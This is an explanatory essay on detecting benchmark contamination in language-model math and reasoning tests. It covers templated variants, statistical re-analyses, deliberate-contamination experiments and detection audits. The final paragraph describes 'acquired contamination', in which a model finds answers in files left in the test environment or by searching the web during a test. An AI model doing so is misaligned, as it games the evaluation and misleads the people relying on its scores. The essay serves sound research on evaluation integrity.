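Take an invented problem in the style of GSM8K. Nora bakes 50 rolls, keeps 2, packs the rest in bags of 6 and sells each bag for $4. How much money does she make? The answer is (50 − 2)/6 × 4 = $32. To turn this into a template, an annotator first decides what may change. Here that is the name, the number of rolls n, the number kept k, the bag size b and the price p. The solution becomes a formula:

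answer = (n − k)/b × p.

The annotator then gives each variable a range, such as 40 to 60 for n, 1 to 5 for k, one of 4, 5, 6 and 8 for b, and 2 to 6 for p. These ranges allow 2,100 combinations, but most give a fractional number of bags. For example, if Nora keeps 3 of 50 rolls and packs the rest in bags of 6, she has 47/6 bags. Requiring that b divides n − k leaves 390 combinations. In one of them, she bakes 57 rolls, keeps 1 and sells the rest in bags of 8 for $5 each, so she earns 56/8 × $5 = $35. With twenty possible names, the template yields 7,800 variants.

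In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), a study from Apple, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues made 100 templates like this from problems sampled at random from GSM8K's 1,319-problem test set. Software checked that no original value remained in a template's text, that the original values satisfied the template's conditions, and that they produced the original answer. People then read ten random variants of each template. After testing the models, the team also reread every question that fewer than two models had answered correctly.

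*LPDS* (Mondorf, Bell and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one of these templates, in which a cook peels a certain number of shrimps a minute and sautés a certain number at a time, and the total must be divisible by both. Conditions like these rule out so many combinations that Mirzadeh and colleagues had to widen the ranges slightly to get enough variants. As a result, the variants have more three-digit answers and fewer short ones than the originals.

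### Comparing a problem with its own variants

A variant has the same domain and solution method as its original, so differences in domain or method cannot cause a score gap between them. The numbers can still make one version harder than another.

The comparison is also more precise than one between two separate sets of problems. For each template, a tester records whether the model solved the original (1 or 0), subtracts the share of variants it solved, and averages these differences over all templates. A hard template lowers both terms, so most of its effect cancels. Suppose the model solves variants of template t with probability p_t, and the original is no easier than a typical variant. With T templates and m variants of each, the standard error of the gap is

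SE = √( (1 + 1/m) × M / T ),

where M is the average of p_t(1 − p_t) over the templates.

For example, say a model solves 96 percent of the variants of 75 templates and 32 percent of the variants of another 25, for an average of 80 percent. Then M is 0.083, and with 50 variants per template the 95 percent margin on the gap is ±5.7 points. Two unrelated sets of problems would need about 380 problems each to give the same margin.

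Generating more variants barely narrows the margin, because each template still has only one original. Even with unlimited variants, the margin in this example would be almost ±5.7 points. With 80 percent power, the smallest gap a tester could detect is about 8 points, and only more templates would lower it much.

Variants can also give evidence about individual problems. If a model solves an original but none of its 50 variants, its true accuracy on those variants is probably below 6 percent, so it either was very lucky or had some advantage on the original. This assumes that the original numbers are no easier than the new ones.

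### The main GSM-Symbolic results

Mirzadeh and colleagues generated 50 variants of each of 100 templates and arranged them into 50 test sets, each containing one variant per template. They tested 25 models, including open ones with 2 to 27 billion parameters and four from OpenAI. Each prompt began with eight worked examples from GSM8K. The table shows some of the scores, in percent.

| Model | 100 originals | Variants | Variants with two added clauses | Variants with an irrelevant statement |
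|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 8.9 | 11.2 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 | 42.0 | 30.5 | 4.0 | 10.1 |

GSM-Symbolic reports that 21 of the 25 models scored higher on the original questions than they typically did on the 50 sets of variants, often by more than one standard deviation. It suggests contamination as one possible explanation. GPT-4o was an exception, scoring almost the same on both.

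GSM-Symbolic also emphasizes how much scores varied among the 50 sets. Gemma2-9b's best score was more than 12 points above its worst, and Phi-3.5-mini's was about 15 points above. This variation is not evidence of contamination, because all 50 sets were new.

In another experiment, Mirzadeh and colleagues changed only the names or only the numbers. New names had little effect on average, while new numbers lowered scores and made them more variable. Memorisation would produce this pattern, because the answer stays the same when Nora becomes Claire but usually changes when 50 rolls become 57. Arithmetic mistakes would also produce it if the new numbers are harder to calculate with.

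### Added clauses and irrelevant statements

Mirzadeh and colleagues made some questions longer by adding one or two clauses. In one question, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so 60 minutes cost $31. The first added clause lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, which brings the total to $24. The second takes 25 percent off any bill above $10, which brings it to $18. With two clauses added to each question, Gemma2-9b-it's accuracy fell from 79 to 42 percent, but o1-preview's hardly changed. A model that has never seen GSM8K would also find longer questions harder, so these results provide little evidence about contamination.

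Scores also varied more from set to set as the questions got longer, and Mirzadeh and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models match patterns instead of reasoning. Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov give a simpler explanation in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025), a reply on the ICLR conference blog. Sampling error is largest at 50 percent accuracy, so when harder questions lower a model's accuracy from 80 percent towards 50, its scores will vary more regardless of how it solves the questions.

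The most widely discussed experiment in GSM-Symbolic adds a statement that looks relevant but should not affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Every model tested did much worse on such questions, and Phi-3-mini scored over 65 points lower than on GSM8K. Showing models eight worked examples of the same question without the added statement generally did not help.

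Contamination is a poor explanation for the errors models make when a variant includes an irrelevant statement. GPT-4o did about as well on ordinary variants as on the original questions, but lost 32 points when the variants included such a statement. A model that had never seen the benchmark could make the same errors if nearly every word problem in its training data used all the numbers given.

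It is unclear how many of the statements are really irrelevant. Apple did not release these questions, so *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 945 similar ones and tested GPT-4o, Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on them. On the full set, the drops were about as large as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then checked the statements and judged only 117 of them irrelevant. It rejected, for example, a remark that an item had been on sale for €12 the month before, because readers might think the sale price applied. On the 117 accepted questions, scores fell by 0 to 2 points, and none of the drops was statistically significant. A second model accepted 36 percent of the statements, compared with 12 percent for GPT-5.5, and the result was the same.

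A sample of 117 is large enough to rule out a 30-point drop, but not a drop of two or three points. The check may also have removed the most misleading statements, because a model confused by a statement is likely to label it ambiguous. At least one of Apple's examples is fairly clear. It gives the prices of school supplies, asks what Liam should pay now, and mentions that prices were 10 percent lower last year. The answer is $291, but o1-preview subtracted 10 percent and gave $261.90. Another example asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of them, and subtracting the donated items there is at least understandable. The original drops therefore probably combined real errors with reasonable readings of unclear questions, and current models seem to make far fewer of the real errors.

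### Whether the drops were significant

To test whether the variants lowered a model's score, Mirzadeh and colleagues compared the 50 new scores with the original one in a one-sample t-test. This test treats the original score as exact, even though it comes from just 100 questions. Gemma2-9b's drop of 7.9 points therefore looks highly significant, because the average of the 50 new scores has a standard error of only 0.4 points. But if the model's true accuracy on such questions is 79 percent, its score on 100 of them has a standard error of about 4 points, and a score of 87 is not quite significantly high.

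Ivanova and colleagues repeated the comparison with a test that allows for this uncertainty. Only four of the 25 models had significant differences. Gemma-7b, Phi-2 and Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 did worse on the variants, and Llama3-8b did better.

Two of those four results are probably clerical errors. In Apple's table, five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models have identical scores and standard deviations on the variants. Gemma-7b scored 50 percent on the originals and its tuned version scored 33 percent, yet both are listed at 25.6 ± 3.25 on the variants. Llama3-8b and its tuned version also share a variant score, though they scored 13 points apart on the originals. Someone may have copied results from one row to the other.

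Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under these assumptions, but they reject the assumptions. They argue that a model that truly understands a question should solve all its variants or none, apart from rare slips, so variation is itself a sign of poor reasoning. This is a fair argument about reliability, but it does not help detect contamination, because an uncontaminated but unreliable model would vary in the same way.

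### The 2026 re-analysis

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, ran 20 of the open models again and analysed the answers with a mixed model. This is a statistical model that estimates one overall effect while letting each template have its own difficulty. If P is the probability of a correct answer, then

log( P / (1 − P) ) = β₀ + u_t + β·V,

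where V is 0 for an original question and 1 for a variant. The term u_t makes template t easier or harder than average, and β is the change common to all templates when new names and numbers replace the old ones. Unlike the test that Ivanova and colleagues used, this one compares each original with its own variants.

The result is usually given as an odds ratio, e^β. Phi-2's was 0.23, so if it had an 80 percent chance of solving an original (odds of 4 to 1), it had a 48 percent chance of solving a variant (odds of 0.92 to 1). To measure the uncertainty, Długosz and colleagues drew 2,000 random samples of whole templates, with replacement, and fitted the statistical model to each.

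Eight of the 20 models did significantly worse on the variants, while chance alone would produce about one such result. Phi-2 fell from 60.0 to 39.7 percent, and the other seven lost between 6.9 and 8.5 points. After a correction for testing 20 models, only Phi-2's drop remained significant. Gemma-7b dropped 24.4 points in Apple's table but only 0.3 points here. Długosz and colleagues attribute such differences mainly to changes in the models' published versions, but a copied row in Apple's table would explain this one better.

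The other 12 models could still be contaminated, because a test with 100 templates, as in the invented example, reliably detects only gaps of about 8 points or more. Of the 20 models, 19 did worse on the variants, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points. But all the models answered the same 100 originals, which may have easier numbers than the variants.

There is good evidence that they do. Ivanova and colleagues looked at the template that Apple printed as an illustration. In the original problem, a child has 62 toys, including 14 bouncy balls. The template allows only 100 to 500 toys and 85 to 200 balls, so it could never produce that problem. Apple's software had checked the original values against the template's conditions, but apparently not against its ranges. Ivanova and colleagues also used a test of simple addition to estimate how often Phi-3.5-mini would get all three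 calculations right. They estimated 86.6 percent with numbers near the original ones and 82.1 percent with Apple's. That 4.5-point difference is close to the model's actual drop of 5.9 points. For Llama3-8B-Instruct, however, the estimated difference was under one point.

Długosz and colleagues then compared the numbers in all the questions. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic was 0.12, which means that the share of numbers at or below a given size differs by up to 12 percentage points between originals and variants. They added number size to the mixed model, measured as the sum of the base-10 logarithms of a question's whole numbers. This sum is about 3.4 for Nora's original problem, which contains 50, 2, 6 and 4.

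With this addition, the drop was no longer significant for four of the eight models. Larger numbers may well explain those drops, but the loss of significance is weak evidence for this, because several of the drops were barely significant to begin with and adding a related variable usually makes an estimate less precise. Apple's data suggest a moderate effect. Gemma2-9b-it got 98.9 percent of its calculations right on GSM8K and 98.3 percent on the variants. If a problem takes four calculations and any mistake spoils the answer, this difference would lower the model's score by about 2 points, compared with a reported drop of 7.9.

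### What the drops imply about contamination

Długosz and colleagues also tried four other prompts on the eight models with significant drops. Two asked for solutions written out in words in new ways, and two asked for a Python program, so the computer did the arithmetic. For five of the eight models, the drop was not significant with any of the new prompts. An effect that depends on one prompt is hard to attribute to memorised answers, though the familiar GSM8K wording of the original prompt might help a model recall them.

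Phi-2 still did worse on the variants than on the originals when either new prompt had it answer in words, but not when it wrote programs. With the simpler program prompt, it solved 63.0 percent of the originals and 66.6 percent of the variants. Długosz and colleagues conclude that the model reasons adequately but struggles to calculate with large numbers.

Memorisation would fit these scores about as well. Switching from the original prompt to programs raised Phi-2's accuracy by 27 points on the variants but only 3 on the originals. Phi-2 may have made few mistakes on the originals because the numbers were easy, or because it had memorised the results of those calculations. With one of the prompts that used words instead of programs, the drop also remained significant after the correction for number size. Phi-2 had also scored about 6 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, so contamination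 seems more likely for it than for the other models here, for which the evidence is weak.

### Functional versions of MATH

GSM8K's problems need only basic arithmetic, whereas MATH, drawn from American high-school competitions, covers seven subjects at five levels of difficulty. Srivastava and colleagues (2024) rewrote part of MATH as programs that generate each problem and its answer from new values (*Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap*). They published three complete sets of generated problems, which they call snapshots.

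Srivastava and colleagues define the reasoning gap as the percentage of a model's original accuracy that it loses on the new versions. A model whose accuracy falls 30 points, from 50 to 20 percent, has a reasoning gap of 60 percent. Among the leading models of the time, the gaps ranged from 58 to 80 percent. They warn that better prompts would probably reduce these gaps.

The Decoder's *Researchers identify a reasoning gap in large AI models* adds that the team had converted 41.2 percent of MATH and tested 13 models. The gap grew with difficulty, which the team interprets as a sign that models solve the easy problems and remember the hard ones. But a relative measure can grow this way without any change in memorisation, because a 10-point loss is an eighth of an 80 percent score and half of a 20 percent score.

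Later models showed smaller losses. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) edited hard problems from the same benchmark and found only small drops when the solution method stayed the same. They attribute this to newer models being more robust. The two studies also used different problems and edits, which may explain part of the difference.

### Putnam-AXIOM

The problems in *Putnam-AXIOM* (Gulati et al., 2025) are much harder. The benchmark contains 522 problems from the Putnam competition, all with a final answer that software can check. For 100 of them, Gulati and colleagues wrote Python scripts that change the variable names, constants and phrasing.

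All twenty models tested did worse on the rewritten versions, and the best one fell from 42 to 22 percent. Chance is an unlikely explanation for that 20-point drop, because the margin of error on the difference would be about 13 points even if the scores came from two unrelated sets of 100 problems. For ten of the other models, the 95 percent confidence intervals for the two scores did not overlap. This is a stricter standard than ordinary significance, since intervals can overlap even when the difference is significant.

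Putnam problems and their solutions are widely available, so memorisation is plausible. The scripts are meant to preserve difficulty, but competition writers often choose constants that make a solution work out neatly, and new constants can make the same method more laborious. Testing a model of similar ability that has not seen the problems would help to separate memorisation from added difficulty. Changing only the variable names would also remove most of the concern about difficulty, although a model might still recognise the problem.

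### Edits that change the method

Huang and colleagues made two versions of each of 279 problems from MATH's hardest level. A simple edit, usually to a number, leaves the original solution method working. A hard edit changes about as little text but makes that method fail. Twelve doctoral students wrote the edits and made sure every answer changed. A second annotator checked each answer, and the team rechecked every case where o1-mini's answer differed.

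In one of the original problems, three of ten people seated around a table are chosen at random to give a presentation, and the task is to find the probability that the three sat in consecutive seats. Of the 120 possible groups, 10 are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three present in a set order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. There are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ordered choices. The second presenter can be any of the ten people and the two neighbours can go in either order, which gives 20 successes and a probability of 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the hard version in only half of 20 attempts. In 30 percent of its failures, it treated the new condition as the old one and followed the original solution.

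The table shows some of the results, in percent.

| Model | Originals | Simple edits | Hard edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |
| MetaMath 13B | 21.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 |

All 18 models did worse on the hard edits than on the originals. This alone doesn't indicate contamination, because the annotators deliberately made these problems harder. Huang and colleagues therefore read 20 errors from each of two models, all on problems where the model had solved an easier version. They attribute 40 percent of these errors for o1-mini and 25 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to memorisation. With only 20 errors per model, the true rate for o1-mini could easily be anywhere from about 20 to 64 percent.

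Huang and colleagues use "memorisation" broadly, to include applying a familiar technique without checking whether it still fits. This reasoning error differs from memorising a particular problem, and it need not come from training on the benchmark. When Huang and colleagues put the original problem and its solution in the prompt, some models copied the old method and did worse on the hard version. Memorisation is clearer in cases where a model gave the result the original problem asked for, even though that problem was not in the prompt.

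The simple edits provide better evidence about training data because the 279 problems come from both splits of MATH. Of these, 164 are from the training split, which developers may properly use for training, and 115 are from the test split. If the edits simply made the problems harder, scores should drop about equally in both groups. But averaged over the 18 models, scores dropped 4.2 points on the training problems and 0.1 points on the test problems.

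MetaMath 13B, an open model specialised in mathematics, shows the contrast most clearly. After simple edits, its score fell from 32.3 to 7.3 percent on the training problems but rose from 5.2 to 7.8 percent on the test problems, a difference of 27.6 points between the two changes, with a margin of error of roughly 10. The model had evidently retained much about the training problems that did not help it solve even close variants. Comparing originals with variants can therefore detect memorisation when there is enough of it. Most models show no sign of having memorised the test problems, though a loss of a few points would be hard to detect with 115 problems.

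### Limits of templates

Templated variants are good at detecting memorised answers but poor at detecting memorised solution steps, because a template generates only close variants of one problem. A model that has learned to subtract, divide and multiply for Nora's rolls can solve all 7,800 variants, yet may fail if she also offers a discount. If it learned those steps from the benchmark's published solution, its scores on the original and the variants will rise together, and the gap between them will not reveal the contamination.

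Variants of the same template differ considerably in difficulty. Mondorf and colleagues searched GSM-Symbolic's templates for variants that make a model fail. Their program changes one variable at a time and keeps the variants for which the model's internal activity is least like its activity on questions it answered correctly. Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy was 2.2 percent below its GSM8K baseline on random variants and 9.0 percent below it on those the search explored. Such a search is useful for finding weaknesses, but a contamination check needs random variants, because a search for failures will find them in any imperfect model, whether or not the model has seen the original questions.

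In more advanced mathematics, changing one number can make a problem much harder or even impossible. The smallest positive whole numbers that satisfy x² − 60y² = 1 are x = 31 and y = 4, which a student can find by trial. Changing 60 to 61 makes the smallest solution x = 1,766,319,049 and y = 226,153,980. With 64 there is no positive solution, because 64y² is itself a square and no two positive squares differ by 1. If an annotator let the coefficient of y² range from 60 to 64, the same template would produce a routine exercise, a very hard search and an impossible task.

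Many proof problems, such as proving that there are infinitely many primes, contain no number to change. Where there is a number, changing it can make the claim false. The usual proof that √2 is irrational also works for √3, but √4 is 2. A template also needs a formula for the answer, which a proof doesn't have. Annotators can therefore convert only some problems, and these may not be typical. *Putnam-AXIOM* has variants for 19 percent of its problems. If contest problems with a neat numerical answer circulate more widely than the rest, the gap measured on them will overstate the contamination of the whole benchmark.

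Developers can also train on the templates, whether by accident or on purpose. Apple published GSM-Symbolic's templates and questions, and changing the numbers offers little protection against a model that has been trained on thousands of other variants. Mondorf and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on difficult variants from 70 percent of the templates, and its accuracy on variants of templates left out of training rose from 69 to 83 percent. Training on the test templates would presumably raise accuracy more. Benchmark makers could keep the templates secret and publish only a few variants, but outsiders would find it harder to notice mistakes like the one in the toy problem's ranges.

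## Experiments that contaminate models on purpose

Outsiders rarely know which models trained on GSM8K, so they cannot check whether the models with gaps on GSM1k or GSM-Symbolic are the ones that did. Researchers can check this only when they know the training data. They put some benchmark problems into the data, keep others out, and see whether the expected gap appears. If they choose the problems at random, a large gap must come from the training.

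### Known doses of test problems

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, divided the questions from seven benchmarks into groups with the same mix of questions. They held 10,000 questions out of the training data and inserted the others 4 to 144 times each. Their largest model, with 1.6 billion parameters, scored 52.1 percent on the held-out questions, 67.6 percent on those inserted four times and 95.4 percent on those inserted 144 times. The gap between inserted and held-out questions grew with the number of copies, from 16 points to 43.

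That model read about 20 tokens of text per parameter. Developers now usually train on much more text, which shrinks the gap. In a smaller model trained at twice that ratio, questions seen 12 times gave a gap of 18 points, but at 15 times that ratio the gap was no longer detectable. Bordt and colleagues also tried inserting questions only early in training, and after enough further training on new text, even 144 copies left no gap. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeats this experiment and also finds a lot of forgetting, though the effect of 144 copies remained statistically significant. The effect of the smallest number of copies was also significant, but the effects of the numbers in between were not. That pattern is hard to explain by memory, and might come from small differences in difficulty between the groups of questions.

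If a model has forgotten the problems it was trained on, a gap near zero correctly shows that its score is not inflated, even though its training data was contaminated.

Bordt and colleagues first had to remove many questions, because every benchmark they used contained near-duplicates or questions whose text gave away the answer to another. If a hidden split contains questions related to public ones in these ways, training on the public questions can raise the hidden score too.

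Contamination can also lower accuracy on held-out questions. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models with 1 or 8 billion parameters. Both models in a pair were trained on the same text, but one was also trained on benchmark questions, each randomly assigned to appear between 0 and 256 times. On three benchmarks, a single copy was enough to raise accuracy on the inserted questions. On questions kept out of training, the contaminated models mostly did no better than the uncontaminated ones, so the gap between their accuracy on inserted and held-out questions measured the inflation fairly well. The exception was WinoGrande, which asks which of two options fills a blank and contains pairs of nearly identical sentences with different answers. Models trained on one sentence of a pair did worse on the other than on completely unseen questions. If a benchmark's makers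 published one sentence of each pair and hid the other, the gap would exaggerate the inflation.

The measured effect of contamination also depends on how the tester samples a model's answers. Schaeffer and colleagues trained models of up to 344 million parameters on as many as 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. When the models always chose the most probable next token (a temperature of 0), up to ten copies made little difference to scores, while about 100 raised them close to the maximum. Testers often use a higher temperature, which makes the choice of token more random. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models, but cut those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40. One wrong token can spoil a recited solution, so the same model could show a huge gap between its public and held-out scores at one temperature and almost none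 at another.

### Training on reworded problems

These experiments inserted exact copies, which a developer's filters are likely to catch. In 2023, Yang and colleagues tested whether reworded copies would have the same effect. They had a strong language model rewrite each test problem, ran an overlap filter on the result, and asked for another version if the filter flagged it. Then they trained Llama 2 and CodeLlama models on the rewritten problems and tested them on the originals.

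Llama 2 13B rose from 54.8 to 85.9 percent on MMLU and from 28.7 to 95.3 percent on GSM8K. CodeLlama 13B rose from 36.0 to 81.1 percent on HumanEval, where GPT-4, then the leading model, scored 67.0 percent. Yang and colleagues describe the results on all three benchmarks as comparable to GPT-4's. Training CodeLlama 13B on HumanEval problems translated into C also raised its score on the Python originals, but only to 48.2 percent.

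A search for shared 10-grams found none of the reworded MMLU questions. Yang and colleagues got much better results by retrieving the most similar training texts for each test problem and asking GPT-4 whether any was a rewording.

The experiment showed that a small model could reach a leading score on a public benchmark through contamination that string matching would not detect. But the training data included a rewording of every test problem, which left no unseen problems for comparison, so the experiment could not show whether a hidden split would have revealed the contamination.

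### Soft contamination in the Olmo 3 data

Rewordings can also arise without anyone copying the benchmark. One problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and programmers have written that function many times for other purposes. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) use "semantic duplicate" for a training text that has the same content as a test problem but different wording, and "soft contamination" for training on such texts.

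The team searched Olmo 3's training data, covering everything from the later training stages and a 1 percent sample of the pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes in total. Olmo 3 is an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. An earlier draft, *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization* (2026), describes the procedure. Software converted each training text and test problem into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, then ranked the texts by their similarity to each problem. A language model judged whether the closest matches were duplicates, and a stronger model checked the matches that the first model had accepted. The team also labelled 190 items by hand and found the judgments generally sound, with occasional mistakes in both directions.

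Every MBPP problem had at least one semantic duplicate, and so did 75.9 percent of the problems from CodeForces, a site for programming contests. The CodeForces share was 28.4 percent when the team checked only the closest match for each problem. The team did not search most of the pretraining data, so the true share is probably higher. Olmo's developers had tried hard to remove test problems, but standard filters detect shared wording and so miss many semantic duplicates.

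These are programming benchmarks, and easy problems were more likely to have duplicates. The same search found no duplicates for MuSR, a set of long reasoning puzzles such as murder mysteries. It found exact copies of about half of ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles, in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data.

### Gains on problems outside the training data

To measure the effect of such duplicates, Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three benchmarks in half and trained Olmo 3 on one half, using exact copies in some runs and new versions with the same content in others. A stronger model, usually Claude Opus 4.5, wrote out the reasoning for each training problem. The researchers then tested Olmo 3 on both halves and on a related benchmark. The unseen half served as a hidden split. The table shows the change in accuracy compared with Olmo 3 without this training, in percentage points,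 and the gap between the two halves.

| Benchmark | Training copies | Seen half | Unseen half | Gap | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Exact | +21.9 | +21.3 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| MuSR | Same content | +21.5 | +21.9 | −0.4 | +1.5 |
| ZebraLogic | Exact | +11.5 | +6.5 | 5.0 | −0.6 |
| ZebraLogic | Reworded | +2.3 | −0.7 | 3.0 | −0.8 |
| MBPP | Exact | +16.6 | +2.4 | 14.2 | −6.1 |
| MBPP | Same content | +8.7 | +7.2 | 1.5 | +11.7 |

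Training on one half of MuSR raised the score on the other half by up to 22 points, but the score on TrueDetective, a set of detective puzzles, hardly changed. Training on texts that were only similar in topic did not help, so the model must have learned something more specific than the topic. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation, because the improvement extends to new problems from the same benchmark but usually not to related benchmarks.

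The evidence that gains spill over to unseen problems is strong for MuSR but weaker for ZebraLogic and MBPP. Olmo 3 had already trained on many of the "unseen" problems in those two benchmarks, or on duplicates of them. The 7.2-point gain on the unseen half of MBPP also has a margin of error of about 9 points if the errors before and after training are independent.

It is less certain that the gains are limited to the benchmark itself. Olmo 3 scores close to chance on TrueDetective, so a real improvement in solving mysteries might not show up there. ARC-Challenge, the related benchmark for ZebraLogic, consists of school science questions, which have little in common with logic grids. HumanEval is much more similar to MBPP, and the HumanEval score rose by almost 12 points after training on MBPP problems with the same content.

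Spiesberger and colleagues then tested a lower rate of contamination. They estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP problem, and applied this rate to MuSR. They made four new versions of each of 125 MuSR problems and put these 500 examples into a training set of 10,000. After ten passes through this mixture, three base models scored higher than the same models trained on clean data.

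| Model | Seen half (points) | Unseen half (points) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | +16.9 | +11.4 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | +13.2 | +9.9 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | +15.3 | +11.4 | 3.9 |

All these gains are statistically significant, but for Olmo 3 the gain on unseen problems appeared only late in training, and part of it arose because the clean model got worse. The dose may also be less realistic than it sounds, because the rate comes from simple programming exercises that people often reinvent, whereas the search found no natural duplicates of MuSR. Because all 125 problems had duplicates at once, one in twenty training examples was a MuSR puzzle.

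### What spillover does to the gap

Suppose the public and hidden splits are equally hard and a clean model would score a on both. Training on the public problems or their duplicates adds g₁ points to the public score and g₂ to the hidden one. The public–hidden gap is then

(a + g₁) − (a + g₂) = g₁ − g₂,

but the public score is g₁ points too high. The gap understates this inflation by g₂, the amount that spilled over.

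In the MuSR run with new versions of the problems, the model's score on the seen, public half rose 21.5 points after training, from 66.0 percent (a) to 87.5 percent. It scored 87.9 percent on the unseen half, so an evaluator with only the two scores from after training would find no sign of contamination. With exact copies of MBPP problems, the gap between the halves accounted for 14.2 of the 16.6 points of inflation. In the lower-dose runs, it would have accounted for between a quarter and a third of the inflation if the halves were equally hard. With only 125 problems in each half, gaps of that size could easily be due to chance.

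A larger hidden split would not help, because g₂ is a real change in the model's accuracy rather than sampling error. A clean reference model would not help either, because it can show only that the two splits are equally hard. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend also reporting the model's score on a related benchmark where it performs well above chance. If the score rises on the target benchmark but not on the related one, the improvement is probably narrow.

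The amount of spillover seems to depend on what the model can learn from the copies. In *Hubble*, the models mostly saw short questions with their answers, and there was little spillover. Olmo 3 was already a capable model, and its training examples included full reasoning from a stronger model, which may have taught it a method for the whole benchmark. The studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this explanation, including when in training the models saw the problems.

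Whether the hidden score is really inflated is also open to argument. A model that has learned to solve MuSR puzzles can in fact solve new ones. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, treat spillover as ordinary generalisation that needs no correction. They suggest that developers deliberately plant some test problems in the training data at known rates. The planted problems show how the model behaves on text it has memorised, and developers can use this to estimate, for every other test problem, the probability m that the model trained on it. If y is the model's mark on the problem (1 or 0) and c is the probability that it would have solved the problem without training on it, the corrected mark is

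m × c + (1 − m) × y.

For example, if the model answered a problem correctly with m = 0.8 and c = 0.3, the problem counts as 0.44 instead of 1. Dropping the suspect problems would be easier, but the score would still be too high if the hard problems leaked more often, because the remaining ones would be too easy. About ten planted problems are enough to calibrate the estimate of m, but the estimate is unreliable for problems the model saw only once, where the detectors barely did better than guessing.

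This correction estimates what the model would score if it had not trained on those particular problems. That is enough to judge how well the model does on MuSR puzzles. But anyone who takes the score as evidence of general reasoning also has to consider the spillover, which neither the correction nor a hidden split will remove.

### An audit of OLMo 2

Researchers can also use known training data to test methods that look for contamination in a model's token probabilities. A June 2026 audit, *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tried three such methods on 25 models, and only 201 of 335 results were correct.

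LLM Dataset Inference collects weak signs of familiarity across a whole set of problems and compares them with those for a set the model was not trained on. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference does the same with a comparison set written by another model. CoDeC adds a second item from the same dataset to the prompt. This usually helps a model predict unfamiliar text, so if it doesn't, the model may have been trained on the dataset.

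The right answers are known for OLMo 2, an earlier model in the Olmo series. Its developers trained it on the training split of GSM8K but not on the test split, and on neither split of MMLU or DROP. Three model sizes and six splits gave 18 decisions. LLM Dataset Inference got 12 right and CoDeC nine, while always answering "not trained" would have got 15 right. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference could not run on GSM8K's test split, which was too small. It got 13 of the remaining 15 decisions right, compared with 12 for always answering "not trained".

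The errors of LLM Dataset Inference are the most instructive for hidden splits. It identified GSM8K's training split at all three sizes, but also flagged the training splits of MMLU and DROP, which the model had never trained on. The audit suggests that differences between the splits, such as difficulty or style, caused these false positives. The method made only four errors in 32 decisions on parts of the Pile, a large text collection whose training and test data are closely matched. Like a score comparison, it needs a closely matched set that the model has not trained on, such as a randomly reserved split.

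The audit concludes that statistical tests cannot yet replace records of what went into the training data. That is a fair reading of the results, although the researchers mostly used each method's default settings, and some methods might do better with tuning.

### Five types of contamination

Even perfect records would not cover everything that can distort a hidden score. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) defines five types of contamination by the countermeasure each one defeats. The paper uses the word for any route by which information about the answers reaches a model other than through the ability the test should measure. A private test set closes only one of these routes.

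In direct contamination, the training data contain the test problems, whether word for word, reworded or translated. If the people who hold the problems never share them, the problems cannot get into the data.

In derivative contamination, the model has read the material the problems came from. For example, if a hospital writes a private test of clinical genetics from published case reports, a model that has read those reports can recall which gene causes which symptoms. Temporal contamination occurs when the answer becomes public before the model's training ends. For instance, a question may ask the model to predict from older evidence which gene causes a disease, although the model has already read about the discovery. In distributional contamination, the problems are new but follow patterns so common in the training data that the model can avoid the intended reasoning. Angulo and colleagues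 suggest checking for this with templated variants. All three types would tend to raise public and hidden scores alike, leaving little or no gap between them.

Acquired contamination happens during the test, when a model finds the answers in files left in the test environment or by searching the web. Even a problem absent from all training data can be vulnerable. This type could also create a misleading gap between public and hidden scores, because a model that can look up only the public answers online will do better on the public split even if it trained on neither.

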